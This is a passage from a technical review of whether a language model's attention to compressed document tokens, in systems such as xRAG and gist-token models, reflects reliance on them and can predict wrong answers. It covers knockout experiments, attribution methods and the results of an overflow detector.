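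The possibility that different attention weights give the same output is also less of a concern with a single injected token. If the ratios among the other weights stay fixed, a head's output changes linearly with the token's attention mass λ. A different mass therefore gives a different output, unless the token's value vector equals the weighted average of the others. Jain and Wallace could rearrange the weights over a whole film review, which allows far more ways to reach the same average. However, this argument applies only to a single head, and changes in many heads could still cancel out or leave the final answer unchanged.

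Redundancy is a serious objection for injected tokens too. Serrano and Smith partly attribute their unchanged decisions to repetition, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. An injected document can likewise repeat an answer that the model already learned in training. In such cases, we should expect some compressed tokens to draw a lot of attention even though removing them would not change the answer.

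It is less clear whether the type of task matters. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a study in which attention agreed with other measures of importance on tasks with two texts, but not on tasks with one. A question with a document resembles the two-text case, so attention might be a useful sign of reliance there, but Jain and Wallace's results only partly support this. When they measured importance by removing one word at a time, its agreement with attention was about 0.43 for pairs of sentences but 0.11 to 0.31 for question answering, which is no better than for film reviews.

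### Weighting attention by the value vector

In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues suggested a partial remedy, which is to multiply each token's attention weight by the length of its value vector, so that token $j$ counts for $a_j \lVert v_j \rVert$ instead of $a_j$. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.80 and a value vector of length 0.1 counts for 0.08, while a compressed token with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 2 counts for 0.10. This corrects the most obvious fault of raw weights, that they overstate sinks.

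The correction has less effect on a compressed token that comes first in the input. The token's value vector in a given head is the same for every question about a document, so multiplying by the vector's length cannot change the order of that head's scores for those questions. It can change the order of scores across documents, and a detector usually has to compare answers drawn from different documents.

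But value-weighted attention still isn't the change that the token makes to the head's output, which also depends on what the other tokens supply. In the earlier example, where the injected token has a mass of 0.40 and the other tokens average 2, the two compare like this:

| Value of the injected token | Value-weighted attention | Change in the head's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | +3.2 |
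| 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

The measure is 0.8 when the token changes nothing, and 0 when the token lowers the output by 0.8. The full product, $\lambda \lVert v - o_C \rVert$, avoids both errors, but it covers only one head in one layer, and the change may have no effect on later layers. Finding out whether the answer depends on the token requires an intervention.

### High attention with little effect

*Progressive Cramming* reports such an intervention on an extreme kind of compressed token. For each text, the researchers start with a fresh vector and keep the language model frozen. They adjust the vector until the model, given the vector and the true words so far, ranks every next token of the text first. They add the text one token at a time and stop when they can no longer get all of it right. *Progressive Cramming* found that one vector could hold an average of 1,438 tokens of a book for Llama-3.1-8B,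 and 430 for Pythia-1.4B. (An appendix notes that when the model has to continue from its own output, it reproduces only 68–70% of the text. Many of the right tokens win by such small margins that rounding differences can flip them.)

The researchers then tested whether such a vector helps or harms the model in ordinary use. In HellaSwag, the model chooses which of four endings best continues a short passage, so guessing scores 25%. They optimised a vector for each passage and put it before the passage. The model could still read every word, so a harmless vector would have left its accuracy unchanged.

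| Model | HellaSwag, passage only (%) | HellaSwag, vector and passage (%) | Mean attention to the vector (%) | Mean attention to the start marker in ordinary input (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 | 40.8 | 38 | 71 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 53.6 | 37.0 | 50 | 56 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 44.0 | 37.6 | 37 | 24 |

The accuracies with the vector cover only the passages it encoded perfectly, more than 95% of the total. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 43.3%. The models also could not make much use of the vector in place of the text. SmolLM2-1.7B scored 34.6% on HellaSwag with the vector alone, compared with 52.4% with the passage.

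A control shows that the harm comes from what the optimisation put into the vector. On MMLU exam questions with five worked examples, a random vector lowered Llama's accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.7%, while a vector optimised to encode the worked examples lowered it to 48.1%. Because the optimised vector changes the answers, it is a good test of whether attention shows where such a change comes from.

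The vector drew 20–60% of the attention in some layers, averaged over heads and all later positions. The table gives the average over all layers, measured on book texts. Even in these averages, the share of attention doesn't track the effect on performance. The vector gets nearly the same share in Llama and Pythia, but it lowers Llama's HellaSwag score by 21 points and Pythia's by only 6.

The researchers used attention knockout to locate the harm within Llama's 32 layers. At chosen layers, they masked the vector's attention scores before the softmax so that no later position could attend to the vector there. They did this in three ways: one layer at a time, from the first layer upwards, and from the last layer downwards. Each time, they measured HellaSwag accuracy and the share of the text's tokens that the model still predicted correctly.

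Hiding the vector at a single early layer sharply reduced the model's ability to reconstruct the text, while HellaSwag accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Hiding it at any one of the late layers, which attended to it most, hardly changed either score. In the cumulative tests, masking only the first several layers returned HellaSwag accuracy to its level without the vector, even though all the later layers could still attend to it. When the researchers masked from the last layer downwards, accuracy stayed about as low as with no masking until the mask reached the early layers. Attention in the late layers was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the harm. The same three tests on Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B, which have 24 layers each, gave the same pattern.

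Two explanations are plausible for why so much attention had so little effect. The vector may have acted as an attention sink in the late layers, with value vectors too small to matter, or its information may have already moved to other positions by then. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them, but in both cases the attention mass in the late layers is a poor measure of influence.

The first reason is quite likely because the vector is at the start of the input, where sinks usually form. An appendix compares the attention it gets in each layer with what the start marker gets in ordinary input. The two profiles are very similar in SmolLM2-1.7B and Pythia-1.4B, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.83, as if the vector served the same function as the marker. The correlation is only 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.05 in Gemma-3-4B, where the vector gets 8% of the attention on average.

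The researchers also removed the start marker to see whether two sinks interfere with each other. In this set of runs, the average length of text a vector could hold in Llama rose from 1,064 to 1,412 tokens, even though the vector's share of attention fell from 38% to 19%. The results varied widely from text to text, and the other model families showed little effect, so this is suggestive at best.

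These vectors differ from the output of a trained compressor. xRAG's projector applies one function to every document and is trained partly on answering questions, while a crammed vector is fitted only to reproduce one text. The solutions also don't generalise. When the researchers fitted a shared set of directions to 50 texts, SmolLM2-1.7B's vectors held 742 tokens on average, but vectors for new texts held only about 9 tokens with the same directions. A trained compressor's token may well act through other layers and need not harm the model.

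Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the attention features Belikova and colleagues used, which come from the middle and last layers. If xRAG's token also acts mainly through the early layers, those features measure attention after most of the effect has taken place. Running the same knockout tests on xRAG could show whether it does.

### Which positions draw on the token

Researchers can also hide a token from some positions instead of at some layers. The mathematics experiment from *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, mentioned earlier, did this with a soft prompt of 256 vectors that makes one model (the student) imitate a further-trained version of itself (the teacher). The researchers had the models read the same 60 written solutions, each cut to its first 4,096 tokens, and compared their predictions at every position. Write $D(A)$ for the average Kullback–Leibler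 divergence between the teacher's predictions and those of model $A$. The share of the soft prompt's benefit that survives a given mask is

$$K(A) = 100 \cdot \frac{D(\text{student}) - D(A)}{D(\text{student}) - D(\text{student with prompt})}$$

The divergence was 0.213 for the student alone and 0.032 with the full soft prompt. The masks gave these results:

| Positions that may attend to the soft prompt | Benefit kept |
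|---|---|
| answer positions only | 80% |
| input positions only | 33% |
| neither | about 1% |

A measurement at question positions covers only the route in the middle row, which delivers a third of the benefit by itself. The two routes' shares add up to more than 100%, so part of the benefit can travel by either route. Different answer positions also needed different information from the soft prompt. Giving them all the same average reading at layer 5 cut the share in the top row from 80% to 28%. They drew on the soft prompt mainly in early layers, as in the cramming experiment.

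The test used a single soft prompt, without confidence intervals, and that prompt mainly encoded a habit of checking intermediate results. The length of the answers probably matters too. When an answer is one token long, the whole effect must pass through input positions. xRAG's short factual answers are much closer to that case than to thousands of tokens of mathematics, so measuring at input positions may miss less of the effect in xRAG.

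Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, also found, for ordinary text, that attention mattered less while the model read the prompt than while it wrote the answer. They hid one sentence in a long document and asked RecurrentGemma-2B, which combines attention layers with recurrent ones, to retrieve it. The unmodified model scored 50.3%. Blocking attention to the sentence during reading raised the score to 63.0%, while blocking it during writing lowered the score to 3.7%. The test was small, with one sentence and one question in 100 prompts, and the model's attention reaches back only 2,048 tokens.

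In the same experiment, retrieval rose to 85.7% when the model could attend only to the key sentence while writing. Michalak and Abreu then kept the average weight on the sentence but spread it evenly over the sentence's tokens, and retrieval fell to 3.7%, even though the attention mass was the same. They consider their way of evening out the weights crude, but the large gap suggests that the mass on a retrieved passage can't show whether the model is attending to the right part of it. A single compressed token avoids this problem because there is nothing within it to spread the weight over.

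### Learning which heads to count

The best evidence in favour of attention comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They define the influence of a piece of text in the same way as reliance: removing the text should make the model's answer less likely. Their method, AT2, predicts this effect from attention weights. It gives each piece of text $s$ the score

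$$w(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h} \, \bar{a}^{(\ell,h)}(s)$$

where $\bar{a}^{(\ell,h)}(s)$ is the attention mass on $s$ in one head, averaged over the answer positions, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a learned coefficient for that head. A head whose attention has nothing to do with influence can get a coefficient near zero.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues run the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, each time hiding a random selection of about half the context tokens from attention at all layers. They record the probability of the original answer in each run and fit the coefficients so that the summed scores of the visible tokens track those probabilities. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only has to be done once for each model.

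They tested AT2 on new examples by removing the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measuring the drop in the log-probability of the answer. They also removed random sets of pieces and measured how well the scores predicted the order of the effects. For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, on summarisation and three question-answering datasets, AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many removals for every new example, and better than gradients. Coefficients learned on general instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task itself.

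Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested a plain average over all heads, which did quite badly on Phi-3.5-mini. The same attention weights therefore contained information about influence that averaging lost. This is a strong reason not to judge attention by pooled features alone. When they used the AT2 scores on HotpotQA to drop the less important passages from the context, the model's answers improved.

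*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images. For every head, its method records the average attention from a stretch of the model's output to a region of the image, which gives 1,152 features in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. A predictor is then trained on these features to estimate the effect of hiding the region. The features come only from cases where the final answer is correct. That may suit attribution, but it would be a weakness in a detector of wrong answers, because the attention patterns behind errors could look different.

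AT2 doesn't transfer directly to a compressed token. It compares many pieces of text within one input and is trained to rank them correctly, but a single compressed token has nothing in its input to be compared with. A detector has to compare the roles of different tokens across questions, and a method can rank the sentences within every document correctly even if the same score means different things in different documents.

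### A direct test for a compressed token

What AT2 does for text suggests how to settle the matter for a compressed token: change the token, measure how much the answer changes, and compare this with the attention mass over many questions. Let $p_i$ be the generator's probabilities for the first token of its answer to question $i$, and $p_i'$ the probabilities after someone alters the compressed token. One measure of the change is the total variation distance,

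$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2} \sum_w \lvert p_i(w) - p_i'(w) \rvert$$

which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they have nothing in common. If the model gives "Paris" 0.7, "Lyon" 0.2 and everything else 0.1 with the original token, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 with the altered one, the distance is 0.3. For answers of several tokens, the drop in the log-probability of the original answer is easier to compute.

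There are several ways to alter the token, and they don't measure the same thing:

| Alteration | Kind of reliance it tests | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| delete the token | on having the token at all | later tokens change position, and a sink may disappear |
| hide it from attention at every layer | on having the token at all | the freed attention goes to the other tokens |
| replace it with a random vector | on having a document's vector there | the vector may be unlike any the model has met |
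| replace it with another document's token | on this document's content | the other document may mislead the model |

Swapping in another document's token comes closest to testing whether the model used this document. The swap keeps a familiar kind of token in the same position, so an attention sink that forms there regardless of the token's content can remain. The result depends on which other document is chosen, so it would be sensible to swap in several and average the distances. The random vector is still worth including as a control, as it was in the cramming experiment.

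A rank correlation can then compare attention with the effect of the swap. Suppose four questions have attention masses of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.12, and the swap changes their answer distributions by 0.30, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.45. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 for mass and 2, 1, 4, 3 for the change, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.6. A real test would need hundreds of questions and should also check how much of the correlation remains among questions of similar length, since length alone can lower the mass.

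It would help to separate questions the generator can answer without a document from those it can't, because the swap may change little for the first group. The test could also compare raw mass with value-weighted mass, question positions with answer positions, and pooled features with learned coefficients for each head. Knockout at groups of layers would then show which layers' attention to count.

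A high correlation would justify treating attention to the compressed token as a measure of reliance. The modest ROC-AUC that Belikova and colleagues obtained would then suggest that reliance is only weakly related to overflow. If the correlation were close to zero, their attention features would have to predict overflow for some other reason, such as the difficulty of the question.

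## How training makes compressed tokens draw too much or too little attention

Even if attention to a compressed token tracked reliance perfectly, using it to detect wrong answers would still require knowing whether heavy reliance makes them more or less likely. A generator that attends to the document is probably using it, but more attention doesn't always lead to better answers. The attention a compressed token gets depends on what its training rewarded, which can differ from answering questions well. Researchers have found one generator that attended to a compressed document so heavily that it stopped following instructions, and another that attended to compressed text so little that it missed facts it needed.

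### A generator that recites the document

In *Rethinking Soft Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a compressor to preserve whole documents. A small embedding model read each document, and a one-layer projector turned its output into compressed tokens for the generator, a frozen Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The only training task was to make the generator reproduce the document, over ten million samples from Wikipedia. This resembles the first stage of xRAG's training, without the question answering that follows.

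Liu and colleagues then gave the generator a compressed passage about the family of Olaf Hustvedt and told it either to repeat the passage word for word or to disregard it and print a fixed string of random letters. The generator recited the passage both times. When the passage was given as ordinary text, the same model followed both instructions. Heatmaps of the attention weights show that the generator attended mostly to the compressed tokens when the passage was compressed, and mostly to the instruction when it had the ordinary text and was told to print the string. The generator also failed to answer ordinary questions about the compressed passage. When asked why Hustvedt's son had left the naval academy, it printed the passage's title and an empty content line.

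Their explanation has three steps, and it starts with the direction of the compressed tokens. Token embeddings (the vectors a model assigns to words at its input) crowd into a narrow cone, so there is some direction $v$ that nearly all of them roughly share:

$$\Pr_w[\cos(e_w, v) > 0] \approx 1$$

Reconstruction depends entirely on the compressed tokens, so training keeps raising their attention scores. Liu and colleagues argue that training does this by turning them towards $v$, which makes their scores positive.

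The length of a compressed token's vector also affects how much attention it draws, because an attention score is a dot product, which grows with the vectors' length as well as their alignment. Suppose 30 other tokens have scores of 0. A compressed token with a score of 3 gets 40% of the attention, and doubling the score to 6 gives it 93%. Liu and colleagues also appeal to the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the capacity of a noisy channel as $C = B\log_2(1 + S/N)$. If the frozen generator fixes the bandwidth $B$ and the noise $N$, a compressed token can carry more information only if its signal $S$ is stronger, and they identify $S$ with the length of the token's vector.

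Finally, reconstruction training never rewards following an instruction, so the attention scores of the other tokens stay low. The softmax turns the gap between those scores and the document's into near-total attention to the document.

### Whether the explanation holds

The argument about direction is incomplete because the softmax responds only to differences between scores. A token with a positive score draws more attention than the others only if they score lower. If nearly every token already has a positive component along $v$, turning a compressed token towards $v$ makes it more like the rest. The model also multiplies each vector by learned matrices before computing scores, and those matrices can reverse the effect of any alignment at the input.

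The argument about length has a more specific problem. Many current models rescale every vector before each attention step, using a function called RMSNorm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in $x$, and $\gamma$ is a learned vector that scales each entry. If $x$ becomes ten times as long, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow tenfold and the result stays the same. *CWM* (2026), which describes a method for adjusting the embeddings of chosen keywords, notes this cancellation in Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B also uses RMSNorm, so compressed tokens with the same direction have the same key in the first layer, whatever their length.

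A vector's length could still matter in later layers. In *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) studied learned vectors that stand for a particular subject, such as someone's dog, in an image generator. These vectors often had lengths above 20, compared with about 0.4 for ordinary words. Given a request for a painting of the dog in a Santa hat, the generator might then leave out the hat, which is a little like the recited passage. Each layer adds an update of limited size to a vector, and an update of length 1 at a right angle turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees but a vector of length 10 by only 6. Kim and colleagues measured an average turn of 21 degrees per layer for the long vectors and 34 degrees for vectors trained at a normal length.

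A compressed token with a long vector could therefore keep its direction through many layers, and draw attention in all of them if that direction suits the queries there. Liu and colleagues propose a different mechanism, and they do not report the lengths or directions of their compressed tokens.

Their argument about length applies better where nothing rescales the vectors. *TokMem* (Wu, Hao and Mou, 2025) stores each task in one learned token, and a frozen model chooses among the tokens by its output scores. The length of a token's vector directly affects these scores. New tokens can grow long enough to outscore older ones regardless of the task, so *TokMem* rescales each new token to the average length of the old ones. But these scores determine which token the model outputs and have nothing to do with attention.

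The remaining cause, a lack of instruction training, is the most convincing of the three. Because the generator is frozen, training can change only the compressed tokens, and it changes them to make the generator recite. Nothing in training penalises a token that makes the generator recite whatever the instruction. This may not fully explain the failures, though, because Liu and colleagues report such failures even with a generator trained to answer questions from document embeddings.

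Reconstruction doesn't seem to be harmful in itself. In a 2024 study of gist tokens, Deng and colleagues added a reconstruction objective to ordinary training on text. At 4-to-1 compression, the model's score for recalling planted facts rose from 40.6 to 62.0. A separate one-layer decoder did the reconstructing, while the main model kept learning to predict text from the gist tokens. Reconstruction probably becomes harmful when it is the only use of the compressed tokens that training rewards.

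### What the heatmaps leave open

The recitation is a clear failure, but the evidence that attention caused it is weak. The heatmaps cover a single passage and come from one generator, and *Progressive Cramming* found that the share of attention a compressed token draws varies a lot between models. The heatmaps can also exaggerate the contrast with ordinary text. A total weight of 0.35 spread over 175 words is 0.002 per word and almost invisible, while the same total on one compressed token appears as a single bright cell. A large share of attention could also accompany the failure without causing it.

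Liu and colleagues never compare attention with accuracy over a test set. They report accuracy on six datasets and attribute the weak results of earlier compressors partly to over-attention, but the scores support this only weakly. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, xRAG with Mistral-7B scored 40.8 as graded by a language model, and the standard Mistral-7B with the full text scored 41.0. The team's own system, SeleCom, scored 50.9. Mistral-7B with the full text also scored 50.9 after they fine-tuned it on the same data as SeleCom's generator, so fine-tuning could explain most of SeleCom's lead over xRAG on this dataset. On HotpotQA, xRAG scored well below the full text (45.7 against 58.6), but lost information would explain that gap just as well as misplaced attention would.

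SeleCom passes the random-string test, and its generator's attention moves almost entirely to the instruction. However, it differs from the failing system in several ways: its compressor takes the question as input along with the document, the compressor is trained on about 14 million synthetic questions instead of on reconstruction, and the generator is also trained. An appendix tests limits on the length of the compressed tokens, but only in SeleCom, where the limits lowered performance. Applying the same limits to the compressor that recites would have tested the theory directly.

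### Reliance that makes predictions worse

Interventions give firmer evidence that a model can rely on compressed text to its own cost. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compressed Memory*, tested nine systems that keep earlier text in reduced form. The task was to predict facts that a generated story had stated earlier. For each system, they set the stored values to zero and measured how much the prediction loss rose. They also trained a comparison model that saw only the recent text. Four of the systems compare like this, in nats (a unit of prediction loss):

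| System | Rise in loss when the memory is zeroed | Advantage over the model trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| xRAG | 6.79 | −0.93 |
| H₂O | 7.69 | −0.22 |
| ICAE | 7.77 | +2.19 |
| Activation Beacon | 7.96 | +1.87 |

H₂O keeps a selection of past keys and values, while ICAE and Activation Beacon compress text into learned tokens. H₂O and ICAE depend on their memory almost equally, but only ICAE benefits from it. xRAG's loss was 3.21 with its memory intact, worse than the 2.28 of a model that never saw the earlier text. This task differs greatly from the questions xRAG was built to answer, and the systems with a negative advantage all performed poorly on it. Oh and colleagues also measured reliance rather than attention. Still, the result shows that more reliance is not always better.

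On TriviaQA, where xRAG does help, about half the gain in F1 (word overlap with accepted answers) came without the relevant document. F1 was 19.4 without a document, 24.8 with a passage retrieved for a different question, and 29.9 with the question's own passage. The wrong passage may have mainly changed the form of the answers, since its effect on how often the output contained an accepted answer was uncertain. A generator could therefore attend to the compressed token, and score better as a result, without using the document's content.

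### A generator that looks only nearby

Gist-token models can fail in the opposite direction. *UniGist* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that compresses a long text by reading it in chunks and inserting a gist token after every few words. Each position can attend to the earlier words of its own chunk, but only to the gist tokens of previous chunks.

Most of the attention stayed within the current chunk, both on textbooks and on a test that hides many similar facts in a long text and asks for one of them. Even on that test, the relevant earlier context received little attention. A lot of the attention also went to the start of each chunk, whether or not anything useful was there, much as with attention sinks.

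Deng and colleagues blame a shortcut in training. The model learns by predicting each next word, and it can usually do this from nearby words alone. In a chunk of 2,048 tokens, a typical position has about a thousand uncompressed tokens before it, and only the first 128 positions (about 6%) have fewer than 128. At most positions, the gist tokens can therefore lower the loss very little, so training does little to make them store details or to make later positions attend to them.

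The loss at each position fits this explanation. Averaged over all chunks except the first, which has no compressed context, the loss was highest at the start of a chunk and fell towards the level of full attention near the end. Deng and colleagues (2024) showed that this also affects answers. With 2,048-token segments, a gist model solved 49.8% of a set of school mathematics problems when it began writing in the middle of a segment, and 31.9% when it began at a boundary.

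The high loss at the start of each chunk in these curves could also arise because the gist tokens hold too little information, even if the model attends to them as well as it can. The reconstruction tests described earlier showed that gist tokens lose some of the wording even at 4 to 1 compression. Training may have taught the model to attend less to gist tokens because they are poor summaries, in which case forcing it to attend more would not help. Low attention and poor summaries probably make each other worse, because a gist token that later positions rarely use gets little training signal to improve.

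### The repair and its results

UniGist removes the chunks during training. Every position $z_t$ can attend to the set

$$\mathcal{A}(z_t) = (S \cup G \cup W_t) \cap \{z_j : j \le t\}$$

where $S$ is a group of 128 fixed sink tokens at the start, $G$ contains all the gist tokens, and $W_t$ is a window covering about 128 recent words. Almost every prediction now has the same small supply of uncompressed text, and the model has to get anything older from the gist tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B and a compression of 4 to 1, Deng and colleagues report these scores:

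| Method | Synthetic recall | Reranking | Retrieval-augmented questions | Average over six task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Beacon | 61.8 | 34.4 | 67.9 | 51.8 |
| UniGist | 91.3 | 45.5 | 71.3 | 60.4 |
| Full attention | 99.3 | 55.1 | 74.5 | 63.9 |
| Full attention, fine-tuned on the same data | 97.4 | 48.4 | 72.7 | 61.4 |

Activation Beacon trains in chunks. The gain over it is largest on synthetic recall, which requires exact facts from far back in the text, and much smaller on retrieval-augmented questions, where a rough memory of the passage is often enough.

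UniGist changed more than the attention pattern, so the whole gain can't be attributed to better use of gist tokens. The sink tokens made training more stable, with a lower loss and fewer sudden jumps in the gradient. Each gist token also shares the position number of the word after it, so inserting gist tokens doesn't change the distances between words. A test of window sizes isolates the shortcut better. On a smaller Llama model, recall and retrieval scores both peaked at a window of 128 words and fell with larger ones, as expected if more nearby text discourages the use of gist tokens.

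After the repair, Deng and colleagues measured loss by position again and found it nearly flat, but a sliding window has no chunk boundaries, so the curve would be flat even if the model ignored its gist tokens. The recall score is more convincing evidence, because facts that far back are outside the window and the model can hardly find them except through the gist tokens. It shows that the model relies on the gist tokens much more effectively, but not how much more attention it pays them, and Deng and colleagues didn't repeat the attention analysis.

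### Attention when writing the summary and when reading it

The attention discussed so far goes from the generator to the compressed tokens. A compressor also attends from the tokens it is producing to the document, and this attention determines what the compressed tokens contain. Papers on compression often plot both kinds in similar heatmaps, which makes them easy to confuse.

Liu and colleagues, for example, overlay the attention of a compressor and a generator on the Hustvedt passage. When asked for the occupation of Hustvedt's grandson, the generator, which read the full text, attended sharply to the words with the answer. The compressor, which hadn't seen the question and so had no way to favour the answer, spread its attention over the whole passage. Liu and colleagues take this spread as a sign that the compressor stores a lot of irrelevant material, but the comparison is better read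 as an argument for showing the compressor the question. The document would then have to be compressed again for every new question. *CoMem*, the compressor in *Beyond Compressing Everything* (2026), takes a similar approach and trains its compressed memory both to preserve the context and to reflect the question.

Attention can also go wrong during compression. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Structural Bottleneck*, found that ICAE's compressed tokens tend to attend to the same parts of a text. Each token gathers information independently, so several may store similar content while other passages get little coverage. Their own compressor assigns content to all its tokens jointly. Replacing this step with ordinary attention over local windows lowered the average F1 from 66.6 to 61.9. *Cognitive Chunking for Soft Prompts* (2026) also examines attention during compression, measuring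 how memory tokens attend to the words of HotpotQA passages.

A detector that uses the generator's attention can't detect these problems. If the compressor left out a date, the generator may attend strongly to the compressed token and still get the date wrong. If the compressor kept the date, the generator may miss it by attending too little to the token. Both can be cases of overflow, but they imply opposite signs for the attention feature. In xRAG, the compressor's attention is in a separate embedding model, while gist-token models have the compressor's and generator's attention in a single matrix. The rows for gist tokens show how much they attend to the text, and their columns show how much later positions attend to them.

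### Setting the sign and the threshold

A detector therefore has to learn from labelled answers whether high or low attention is suspicious for a given compressor. Suppose one system recites its documents, and its average attention mass on the compressed tokens is 0.50 for wrong answers and 0.20 for right ones. A second system gives its compressed tokens too little attention, and its averages are 0.02 for wrong answers and 0.08 for right ones. A rule that treats low attention as suspicious would work on the second system but rank the first one's answers backwards. Reversing a ranking this way turns an ROC-AUC of 0.70 into 0.30. The threshold doesn't transfer either, since a cut-off of 0.05 suits the second system but would flag almost nothing in the first.

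Other training objectives may lead to other patterns. *CompLLM* (Berton, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2025) trains a compressor so that the generator's hidden vectors, while it writes an answer, match those it would have with the full text. This penalises the compressor when its tokens influence the answer too much as well as too little. Halving 128,000-token inputs this way raised Gemma3-4B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 0.02 to 0.38. Berton and colleagues suspect that the model's attention is less diluted when there are fewer tokens. If so, more attention per compressed token would be a good sign.

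Both faults could occur in one system, so that some wrong answers come with very low attention and others with very high attention. A linear classifier given only the average mass could miss this pattern entirely, because its predicted chance of error can only rise or only fall as attention increases. Adding the square of the mass as a feature, or using a nonlinear classifier, would allow for the pattern. Anyone who retrains the compressor or the generator should also refit the detector, because retraining may change whether errors come with low or high attention.

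## Whether attention to a compressed token predicts a wrong answer

Only one study, by Belikova and colleagues, seems to have tested directly whether attention to a compressed token predicts errors. They tried to predict which answers xRAG's compression would make wrong. A classifier that used attention features did better than guessing. A probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors) did clearly better than that, using only question and document vectors that exist before the generator runs. They concluded that compression already determines which answers will fail, and that running the generator adds no signal. Their scores support only part of this conclusion, and much depends on what counts as overflow.

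### The definition of overflow

The study defines overflow for question $i$ as

$$\mathcal{O}_i = \mathbf{1}\big(\mathcal{T}_i^{\text{ref}} = 1 \;\wedge\; \mathcal{T}_i(\mathbf{C}_i) = 0\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_i^{\text{ref}}$ is 1 if the generator answers correctly from the full text, and $\mathcal{T}_i(\mathbf{C}_i)$ is 1 if it answers correctly from the compressed tokens $\mathbf{C}_i$. The whole expression is 1 when the generator answers correctly from the full text but incorrectly from the compressed tokens, and 0 otherwise. For example, overflow occurs if the generator names the right river after reading the passage but the wrong one after receiving the compressed token. For graded scores such as F1, Belikova and colleagues suggest counting any drop of at least $\epsilon$ as overflow, but they leave this version for later work.

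Overflow covers only some wrong answers, because the study leaves out every question that the generator gets wrong from the full text. In the four-dataset averages for xRAG given earlier, the generator got 53.9% of questions wrong from the full text. The results therefore don't show how well attention would predict errors among all the answers a working system gives.

### The experiment

Belikova and colleagues presented this work, which they call preliminary, at a student research workshop in March 2026. They used xRAG-7B, the variant with Mistral-7B as its generator, on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and SQuADv2, a dataset of questions about given Wikipedia passages. They report that xRAG's training data included all three datasets, although *xRAG* does not list HotpotQA among its training sets. Compression may well fail more often, or in other ways, on material outside the training data.

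For SQuADv2, GPT-4o-mini judged whether an answer meant the same as the reference answer. For the other two datasets, an answer counted as correct if it contained any accepted answer as a substring. The team kept the questions that the generator had answered correctly from the full text, and trained classifiers to predict which ones it would get wrong when given the compressed token instead.

The hand-made features, including attention, went into a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. The probes worked directly on vectors. Each test used five-fold stratified cross-validation: the questions were in five parts with equal shares of overflow, and each part in turn served as the test set for a classifier trained on the other four. The average ROC-AUC scores were:

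| What the classifier uses | Available | TriviaQA | SQuADv2 | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| document length, perplexity and compressibility | before compression | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.541 |
| saturation statistics of the compressed token | before the generator runs | 0.568 | 0.529 | 0.533 |
| attention features | after the generator runs | 0.627 | 0.608 | 0.623 |
| document vectors | before the generator runs | 0.687 | 0.662 | 0.653 |
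| question and document vectors | before the generator runs | 0.725 | 0.703 | 0.720 |
| the generator's hidden vectors for both | after the generator runs | 0.719 | 0.713 | 0.733 |

In the top row, compressibility is how much a standard file compressor can shrink the document.

Attention averages 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the probe on question and document vectors. On SQuADv2, attention does no better than the three simple facts about the document: the scores are 0.608 and 0.605, and each varies by more than about 0.02 between folds. Attention clearly beats the document facts only on HotpotQA, where those facts are little better than guessing.

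The paper doesn't give the number of questions or the share that overflowed. The attention scores vary between folds by 0.012 to 0.020, roughly what chance would produce with one or two thousand questions per fold. If the folds are that size, the averages are probably accurate to within about 0.02. Without the overflow rate, readers can't work out how many of a detector's alarms would be false.

### Attention in the middle and last layers

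Attention features from each layer separately, and from both together, gave these scores:

| Layer | TriviaQA | SQuADv2 | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| middle | 0.620 | 0.581 | 0.603 |
| last | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.615 |
| both | 0.627 | 0.608 | 0.623 |

On HotpotQA, attention in the last layer predicts overflow slightly better than attention in the middle layer. Nearly all the last-layer weights at question positions have no effect on the answer, so they probably reflect something other than what the generator takes from the document, such as how hard the question is.

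On SQuADv2, each of the two layers scores about 0.58 alone and together they reach 0.608, so they seem to carry partly different information. The other 30 layers might add more. In the cramming experiment, the early layers carried nearly all of the compressed token's effect, but this study reports no attention scores for early layers.

The attention scores also combine several features, including entropy, which carries little information about the compressed token. Belikova and colleagues don't report a score for attention mass alone, or whether overflow is associated with high or low mass. Attention to the compressed token itself may therefore predict overflow with a score below 0.62.

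### Saturation statistics

The study also tested whether an overloaded token can be recognised from its vector alone. The idea is that a useful vector has some structure, while a vector that has to hold too much looks like noise. Three statistics measure this structure in a vector $\mathbf{v}$ with $d$ entries.

Hoyer's sparsity measures how far a few large entries dominate:

$$H(\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 / \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

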